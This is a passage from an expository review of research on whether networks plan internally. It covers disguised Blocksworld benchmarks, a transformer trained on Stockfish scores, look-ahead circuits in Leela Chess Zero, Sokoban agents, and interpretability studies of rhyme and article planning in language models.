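Researchers can't control what a commercial model has read in the same way, so they have tried to make familiar puzzles unfamiliar. Blocksworld is a classic test for planning programs in which the solver has to rearrange towers of labelled blocks on a table into a given pattern. It can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. To move the bottom block of a tower, it first has to clear away all the blocks above.

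PlanBench, a collection of planning tests from 2023, includes a disguised version of Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld. The rules are the same, but unrelated words replace the usual ones, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "on top of" might become "craves". The prompt explains every rule, and a person could translate the puzzle back. The new words don't affect conventional planning programs, because those programs use only the rules. If a model solves the ordinary version but fails the disguised one, its success probably depended on having read a lot about stacking blocks.

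Early chatbots failed in this way, and for a while their failure was some of the best evidence that language models could not plan. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) reran both versions on 300 four-block puzzles, using models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Ordinary words | Disguised words | Average tokens written (ordinary / disguised) |
|---|---|---|---|
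| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 0% | 71 / 1,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% | 353 / 1,479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40% | 2% | 760 / 1,142 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% | 556 / 3,837 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 3,633 / 16,186 |

QwQ-32B is the only model in the table that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

Accuracy can drop under renaming for reasons other than missing cues. Across 15 sets of replacement words, QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It was lowest when the words suggested some other sensible activity, such as planting and harvesting, and higher when the words were unrelated. Their everyday meanings seem to have interfered, as they might for a person told that "attack" means "pick up". When the replacements were random strings of letters, QwQ identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and solved it in about 2,000 tokens, so its training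 data probably included something similar.

### From four blocks to several hundred

The best models have since overcome this failure. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and could take more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The disguised version replaced all names with random strings.

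| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. It ran on a single processor with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, though planning programs of this kind typically need only seconds. The language models needed far more computing power.

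In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the renaming, which is strong evidence that it can work from rules it has just read.

Solving Blocksworld doesn't require search, though. A solver can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This always works and never requires comparing possible futures. Gemini often did this. Its long Blocksworld plans show that it can carry a known method through hundreds of steps without losing track, which earlier models could not do. Sokoban is hard to solve without looking ahead, and there Gemini solved 15 problems while the planning program solved 22. But Gemini did slightly better than the program on Floortile, in which robots can trap themselves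 behind tiles they have painted, so its success isn't limited to domains with an easy method.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) connects Blocksworld with the star. The table is the centre and each tower is an arm. To reach a particular block, the solver has to use a shuffled list of facts such as "b7 is on b4" to find which tower contains it, much as the small networks had to find which line led to station 40. Gemini 3 Pro could do this in towers where small networks trained on finished routes would be guessing, because it could trace the connections in writing before choosing its first move.

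The researchers also looked at whether its plans were as short as possible. In their main tests, no two goal blocks started in the same tower, so the shortest plan has a simple length:

2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

The shortest plan for three goal blocks with 3, 5 and 2 blocks on top of them takes 24 actions. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, while the planning programs, limited to 60 seconds, failed at about 25. When Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or towers, Gemini still found shortest plans but began to fail at about 90 goal blocks.

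They then put two goal blocks in each tower, so the order of clearing mattered. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems, as before, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. (The 21% seems inconsistent with the paper, which describes all valid plans in the main tests as optimal.) Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model had learned a good strategy for independent towers and used a cruder one when the towers interfered with each other. A full search would have accounted for the interference.

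The newest PlanBench scores vary widely between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of disguised Blocksworld puzzles without help, and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4's score is probably a poor measure of its ability. It averaged 28% over four PlanBench tests, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, perhaps because GPT-5.4 wrote little or no reasoning at the settings used. Each run had only 50 problems, and another language model judged the answers. All these tests predate GPT-6 Astra.

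### Imitation, size and later training

The failure on star-shaped graphs comes from imitating finished routes by predicting them one token at a time with the correct earlier steps in view. More examples or a different architecture didn't help, but a small change to the network's input or what it was trained to predict often did. ALPINE's missing connections have a similar cause, since the training objective favours routes in the data over correct routes that never appeared there. Network size matters too, because Wang and colleagues' transformers lost accuracy when the map had many more points than the transformers used numbers to represent each point. Nobody has shown whether network size also explains the difficulty of learning to search large graphs. Larger networks didn't help within the range tested, but they were all far smaller than a commercial model.

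Only some models collapsed on the disguised puzzles, and training after pretraining appears to account for most of the improvement in later models. GPT-5 solved 205 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, while GPT-4.1 solved 20, and they think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely reason. But the two models may also differ in their pretraining. QwQ allows a cleaner comparison because it was made by training Qwen2.5-32B further. That training raised the score from 21% to 96% on the ordinary puzzles and from 0% to 35% on the disguised ones.

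Pretraining still supplied part of what QwQ used. As QwQ reasons about a disguised puzzle, its internal representation of "attack" gradually becomes less like the everyday word and more like its representations of the other words that stand for "pick up". When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted these later representations at an early stage of the reasoning, accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points, so the model does use them. When the base model read QwQ's reasoning, its representations changed in much the same way, but a little more slowly. The base model could therefore already adapt to the new meanings, but when it worked alone it wrote less than a tenth as much as QwQ and solved none of the puzzles.

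## Look-ahead inside networks trained on chess and Sokoban

Researchers usually can't check how a writer reached a decision, but they know how a chess engine chooses a move. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, explores many sequences of moves and replies before it recommends a move. Training a network on Stockfish's output is therefore a clean test of what a network learns by imitating a system that searches.

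### Copying Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. At a twentieth of a second per move, this took the equivalent of about 24 years on one processor and produced 15.3 billion scored moves. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To play, the network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass, and the program picks the highest-scoring one without exploring what might follow.

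In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Memorization explains very little of the puzzle score, because only about 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

This is a textbook example of an amortised policy, because Stockfish did all the searching before training. Each estimate takes one forward pass, so a hard position gets no more computation than an easy one.

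The network was weaker than Stockfish, the engine that scored its training data. With the time limit used for that scoring, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and in a tournament it was about 410 Elo points stronger. A chess master who looked at the network's games found occasional tactical mistakes. Bots may punish these more than people do, which is one possible reason the network's Lichess rating against bots was only 2299.

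The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Several moves might all score close to 100%, and because the network had no record of its previous moves, it could switch between ways of winning until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five all scored above 99%, so search during play contributed a little to the Lichess ratings.

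The scores gave the network more to learn from than Stockfish's chosen moves would have. Small networks trained to predict scores were about 250 Elo points stronger than one trained on the same number of examples to predict only Stockfish's preferred move. Human text is more like the preferred moves than the scores.

*Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026) later tested a network of the same size that learned by copying moves. The network still made legal moves in positions and chess variants that it had never met in training. A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, reports that the network played worse than conventional programs that search, though the gap was smaller in games against people on Lichess.

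Search during play also helps language models, which evidently miss much of its benefit in a single forward pass. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025) reports significant gains in chess and other games from two methods. In one, the model guides a separate search program, and in the other it writes out a tree of possible moves as text.

### Can a copy beat its teachers?

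Ruoss and colleagues thought that a network trained on one strong teacher was unlikely to do much better than that teacher, but a network trained on many weaker teachers can do much better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the moves of Lichess games, written as text, without showing them the board or giving them the rules. One network learned from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, yet both reached about 1500.

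Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves at random. A network that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 60% and each bad move 10%. A program that picks its move at random according to these probabilities plays exactly as well as the players, while one that always picks the most likely move plays the best move every time.

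A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. With k players, a perfect imitator's probability for move y in position x is

f(y | x) = (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)) / k

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i would choose y. Drawing moves from this average earns the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's. At a temperature near zero, the network instead plays the move with the highest average probability, which works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature beats every player if and only if this vote does.

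The vote removes mistakes that players make independently, but not those they share. If most players overlook the same sacrifice, the network will too. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from a small share of positions. They also found that a network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which they link to less varied data.

These results fit tailcalled's expectation that a network trained by imitation can do slightly better than the people it copies. But the network does better by making fewer slips, which doesn't require it to look further ahead than they did.

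### Inside Leela Chess Zero

You can't tell from a network's rating whether it looks ahead internally, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a network's activations in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine combines a network with a tree search, but they switched the search off and studied the network alone. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and its Lichess rating is above 2600 even with a single forward pass per move.

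This network learned from the searches of an earlier version of Leela, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. If 70% of the search's visits went to lines beginning with a certain knight move, the network learned to give that move a probability of 70%. It also learned to predict who would win, so it did not learn purely by imitation. In each position, however, the target for its choice of move covered only the next move and left out the later moves that the search had explored.

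Jenner and colleagues looked for chess positions where looking ahead should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, dropped those that a weaker network could solve, and kept the 22,500 that Leela did solve. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. Giving up the knight makes sense only because the third move, White's rook to h4, is checkmate.

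Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could look for information about the third move on the square where it would land. They started with causal interventions. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing one piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.

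In the early layers, only the altered square mattered much. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became unusually important. Overwriting it at layer 10 was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential remaining square had, on average, less than a third of that effect. By the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most.

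The information must therefore move from one square to the other. In a transformer, components called attention heads copy information between tokens. One head in layer 12 often copied it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This head has 4,096 links, one for each pair of squares. In more than 10% of the puzzles, cutting the link between those two landing squares had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

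Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could show what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of that square. In 60% of the puzzles, the probability of the right first move fell at least as much as in the previous test. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

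Finally, a probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, based on Leela's activations, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. The probe result alone would show only that the activations contain this information, but the interventions show that Leela uses it.

This was strong evidence of look-ahead but not of search, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares lines. They had also selected positions that favour look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The opponent's move also seemed to have little influence of its own, whereas a search through a game has to consider the opponent's replies. Jenner and colleagues point out, however, that most replies in these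 puzzles were obvious.

### How far Leela looks, and when it plays something else

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. Probes could still read the landing square of the fifth move and, much less accurately, that of the seventh. They also detected information about the opponent's replies, but, as in the earlier tests, overwriting the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect.

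Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally. Overwriting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is close to what a search should do when one of the futures it represents is damaged. However, the test compared only two lines of three moves each.

Other results make Leela look less like a general searcher. The head in layer 12 matters most when a piece has just been captured on the square it moved to, and more when checkmate is near. A different head is more active in longer puzzles without checkmate. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head matters much. But the head in layer 12 responds to the same pattern of squares in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so it doesn't just implement a rule for one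 depth. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Leela may well have several specialised look-ahead mechanisms that cover common kinds of tactics.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela doesn't always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, Leela would have chosen the right move at a middle layer but chose a different one by the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones that met the same difficulty criteria.

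Leela still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interventions on the third move's square had similar but somewhat smaller effects. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safety. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. When they altered the activations at layer 13 so that Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had previously failed and made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

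Leela's preference for safety did not come from the search used in its training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. Positions like these had probably never come up in training, where playing safe was usually a good rule. Leela therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics can override the look-ahead. The definition of internal search requires the comparison of futures to determine the output, which it didn't in these puzzles.

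### Sokoban agents trained by reward

Sokoban allows the opposite test, because a network can learn the game without a demonstrator. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with reinforcement learning on 900,000 small levels, each with four boxes. The network earned 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for every step. The researchers gave it no solutions, no model of the game and no search program, but they did build in a loop that runs the network's three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

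A probe could predict from these activations which way each box would move, up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations also changed what the agent did. The researchers tried to redirect a box in each of the other three directions, and at least one attempt worked 82.5% of the time, not counting moves that would obviously have trapped the box.

When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps before its first move, its plans became longer and more accurate, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. The agent also gained extra time without being made to wait, by sometimes walking in a circle before a push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained the network with an option to stand still at a smaller penalty, it stood still for part of the time it would have spent circling.

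Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, followed the plans of a similar agent as they formed. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two ends met. In one level, the agent first planned a short route for a box, but the route was blocked, and the agent replaced it with a longer one before moving the box. In another, it revised its plan for which box should go to which target.

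Bush and colleagues also built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. A similar change made it push a box along a longer path 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes of the same size.

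During training, readable plans appeared at about the same time as the benefit from extra thinking steps. This suggests that the agent uses the extra steps to work on its plans, not just to wait for a better moment to act.

Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that their agent really searches. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or assigned each a value, and concluded with low confidence that it improves a single plan by heuristics. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, traced the mechanism through the network's weights and found more than they had expected.

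The network stores its plans in sets of activations that the study calls path channels, with separate channels for each direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The plan forms in four stages:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as the beginnings of routes.
2. Its weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and turn only when the way straight ahead is closed.
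3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

To test the last stage, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The agent therefore represents competing futures and chooses between them, at least when a box can go more than one way.

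The agent compares routes somewhat differently from a textbook search. The values in its path channels don't encode a route's length, even though the agent loses points for each step. It usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also found that the weights bias it toward some directions when routes are otherwise equal.

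Even so, the mechanism meets the definition of internal search fairly well, because possible routes form, obstacles rule some out, and the winning route determines the next move. It also keeps working on larger boards. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten levels, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the weights that extend routes 40% stronger. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, which seems fair for an agent whose objective is to get boxes onto targets in a small puzzle.

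### Copying and reward compared

Leela learned mainly from the results of a search algorithm, and the Sokoban agents learned from rewards. Both came to represent moves they had not yet made and use them to choose the next one. Networks can therefore develop look-ahead with or without a demonstrator to copy.

Leela is the more informative case for the argument from copying. Its training target showed how much the search favoured each possible next move, but not the continuations behind those preferences. Leela still learned to represent the third move and use it to choose the first. It had no record of the search from which to copy this step, so it must have learned the step because doing so improved its predictions. A network trained on text that omits an author's reasoning could likewise still learn to do some of that reasoning.

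The evidence that routes compete is more complete for Sokoban, but this doesn't show that reward teaches search better than imitation does. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth of Leela's, so researchers can trace its workings much more fully. It also has a built-in loop, whereas Leela's look-ahead has to fit within 15 layers. The loop may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without one. Nobody has trained the same network on the same game once with reward and once by imitation, and compared the internal workings of the two versions.

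Like AlphaGo Zero and DreamerV3, the Sokoban agents had too much help from their designers to show how hard planning was to evolve. Gradient descent found a planning mechanism within tens of millions of steps, but the designers had given the agents a network whose layout matched the board and a reward for each box they pushed onto a target.

Leela also had advantages over a language model. Its training targets scored every legal move instead of identifying only one, its input always showed the whole position, and all its examples came from chess. A language model in pretraining learns from text by people who seldom mention the options they rejected, may leave out much of the situation, and write about many unrelated subjects.

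## Planning ahead inside language models

In chess, researchers could look for Leela's third move on the square where it would land. Ordinary text has no such squares, so they need passages in which a later word clearly constrains the words before it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient example because the second line has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A writer who settles on a rhyme such as "night" before starting the second line can write towards it, rather than risk reaching the last word and finding that no rhyme fits.

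A language model could write a rhyming couplet by improvising, looking for a rhyme only when the second line is nearly finished, or by settling on the rhyme first and choosing words that lead up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell which one it used.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second system to break down much of the model's activity into 30 million features, which are patterns that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a place or a rhyme sound. Researchers can turn a feature up or down during a run and see what changes. For example, the model correctly named Austin as the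 capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced its Texas features with California features.

For the rhyming test, researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, though they had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both.

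Interventions showed that the model used these features. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line about a powerful habit, which changed the middle of the line as well as the ending. The "rabbit" features at the line break had strengthened other features that promote comparisons, and the word "like" suits a comparison with a rabbit. Changing the planned-word features affected the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break, not at other tokens.

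The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while Haiku completed 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines ended in the inserted word. In one poem, the first line described the moon's gentle light, and Haiku originally ended the second line with "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote about the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit.

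The rabbit couplet is good evidence that Haiku can write towards a chosen word, but weak evidence that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the features in the other half, or Haiku may have improvised. They also say that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes.

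### Why reading a future word is not enough

Before this, researchers had mostly looked for planning with probes. If a probe could read a later word from a model's current activations, some took this as a sign that the model had planned that word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen object that a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass this test. A probe could probably predict its output many numbers ahead, but the model only has to add two each time.

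Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read from its activations. They repeated an experiment in which models continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. A probe could predict fairly well, from Llama 3's activations at the end of the prompt, which of the four most common animals the model would name. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually still named the original one. The words before the animal also gave little sign of preparation, because words like "small" and "curious" fit almost any animal.

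They therefore count a model as planning only if one internal representation meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write a particular word or idea later on, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or idea.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. Haiku's "rabbit" features meet both conditions, since they affect the last word and the earlier choice of "like".

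### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first tested one of the shortest possible plans. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant" but "a" before "bookkeeper", so the right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

They gave hundreds of such sentences to five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When the answer was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the larger of the middle two did better than the smaller, and the largest model was right more than 80% of the time.

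In a second task, models had to say how many animals were left after some had gone away. If only one of five dogs is left, the model has to write "is" before it writes the number. The smaller models could do the subtraction when they reached the number, but they didn't use the answer one word earlier to choose the verb, so they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. Switching these features off made models that had correctly written "an" less likely to do so. Making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed to write it. Boosting randomly chosen features did not have this effect. The interventions hardly affected sentences that needed "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and need information about the noun only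 when the default is wrong.

Simpler explanations might account for these results. The feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often appear together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all the other features constant, which left only the direct effect. The interventions then had much less effect, so the noun acts largely through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the verb and the number vary separately.

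Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found similar effects in 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used a technique called steering, in which they calculated the difference between a model's average activations on questions about, say, an eye and questions about a heart, then added it to the model's activations as it read a new question. Steering the model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, but it wrote "heart" much less often than it would have if asked about a heart without steering.

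One test by Maar and colleagues separates the planned answer from the grammar. A model reads that there were seven keys and four were lost, and has to complete "Now there". When they steered Gemma3 27B, the strongest model they tested, towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". Steering must therefore have changed the planned answer, not just the verb. However, this was their clearest example, and steering rarely changed the number on other prompts.

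The ability varies between tasks even within one model. The Qwen-3 models did worse on Spanish nouns, where the article depends on gender, and had few features for the coming noun. Chinese has counting words that depend on the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one noun with those for another changed the counting word as expected in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks, starting with common ones that matter most for prediction error, rather than developing a single planning mechanism for all of them.

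### Where other models keep the rhyme

Writing a whole line of verse requires a longer plan than choosing an article does. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, the largest produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its activations suggested that it mostly improvised, with little sign of planning as it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect line endings became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. It then chose a word to match.

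They then swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another couplet. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The middle of the second line often changed too. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and new second lines and had the model complete each with the swapped features still in place. The model reached the new rhyme equally often from either line, so the changes in the middle had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

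There were a few exceptions in the larger models. Sometimes a feature for "night" became active just before the model wrote "in the night", so the model seemed to be preparing a short phrase. Hanna and Ameisen tested such features by turning them up while the models continued children's stories. The largest model sometimes wrote a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" when the feature for "dream" was turned up. However, only about 10% of its continuations made sense, contained the target word and adapted the preceding words to it.

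Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked more closely at the line break. They used probes to detect the coming rhyme there in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and the signal generally grew with model size. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far better than they predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary passages, where they did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

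To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced activations at one token with those from a prompt that ended in a different word. For example, one first line described a sudden sense of fright. When they inserted the activations for "fear", a model completed the couplet with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

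| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. The others depended on the last word of the first line. A model can read that word when it produces the rhyme, so this dependence alone does not show that it planned ahead. The probes had found the rhyme at the line break in several models that did not use it there, which supports Hanna and Ameisen's warning about probes.

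Replacing activations in a single layer of Gemma-3-27B had the largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of second lines switched to the other rhyme. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for most of this effect. When only these heads brought the other rhyme to the line break, 57% of lines switched, about 90% of the peak. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the peak ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A larger steering test confirmed the difference between the models. Replacing the outputs of the parts of the network that process each token separately had no effect. The five heads therefore seem mainly to copy the rhyme sound to the line break, which is simpler than choosing a target word.

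### Do the middle words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion than Hanna and Ameisen, describing this kind of planning as universal and present even in models with a billion weights. They steered each model from one rhyme sound to another. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and in most it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, an older model that Ma and Rui did not test.

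Researchers tested backward planning by removing the last word from the second line a model had written and asking the model to complete that line without seeing the first. In one example, the removed word was "trick" and the model had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If it writes "trick" again, the line's other words must have led towards that ending. All 23 models restored the rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

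The two tests measure slightly different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the new rhyme features on while the model completed each line, and a strong push towards a rhyme could hide the smaller contribution of the words before it. Maar and colleagues' test removes that push, but a line can pass it because of just the few words before the rhyme. One of their steered lines ends with "bathed in a golden light", and "bathed in a golden" may be enough on its own to suggest "light".

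Other evidence suggests that the preparation is mostly short-range. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually influenced the output only towards the end of the line. This fits the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Steering may change the subject of a line as well as its rhyme, since words like "light", "night" and "bright" have related meanings, and this could explain some of the change in the middle words.

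Most of these models also seem to aim for a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "night" instead of "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This may help explain why *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no planning when Gemma-2-2B was given the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word. The paper's criteria required a representation of a specific word, so a model that represented only the sound in advance would not have met them.

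### Planning in code and path-finding

The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer programs. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming problems that a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions could solve. They counted the model as planning if suppressing a feature for a later token changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later token from the program. By these criteria, the model planned on 13 problems and improvised on 11. They could not classify the rest, partly because suppressing a feature sometimes made the model write nonsense.

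In one problem, the model had to calculate how many balls form a triangular pyramid with n layers. The answer is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. As the model was about to write the first bracket of the formula, a feature for the later "2" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model stopped using the formula and wrote a different, incorrect method.

The "2" clearly influenced the code the model wrote before it, but this may be closer to remembering than to planning. The formula is well known, and a model that has recalled it will have some representation of its later parts. The choice of the first bracket then depends on the "2" just as the first word of a proverb depends on the rest. Nainani and colleagues' criteria don't distinguish recalling a familiar sequence from working out a new one.

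Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared small models trained on artificial sentences with others trained on path-finding puzzles, and found that preparation for later tokens depends mainly on the task. They measured how much information the activations before the first output token contained about later tokens. For the sentences, this information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial level ten tokens later. For short paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first. The researchers suggest that the model may have worked backwards from the goal, as a person might, but they did not test this by changing the activations.

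### Targets without a visible comparison

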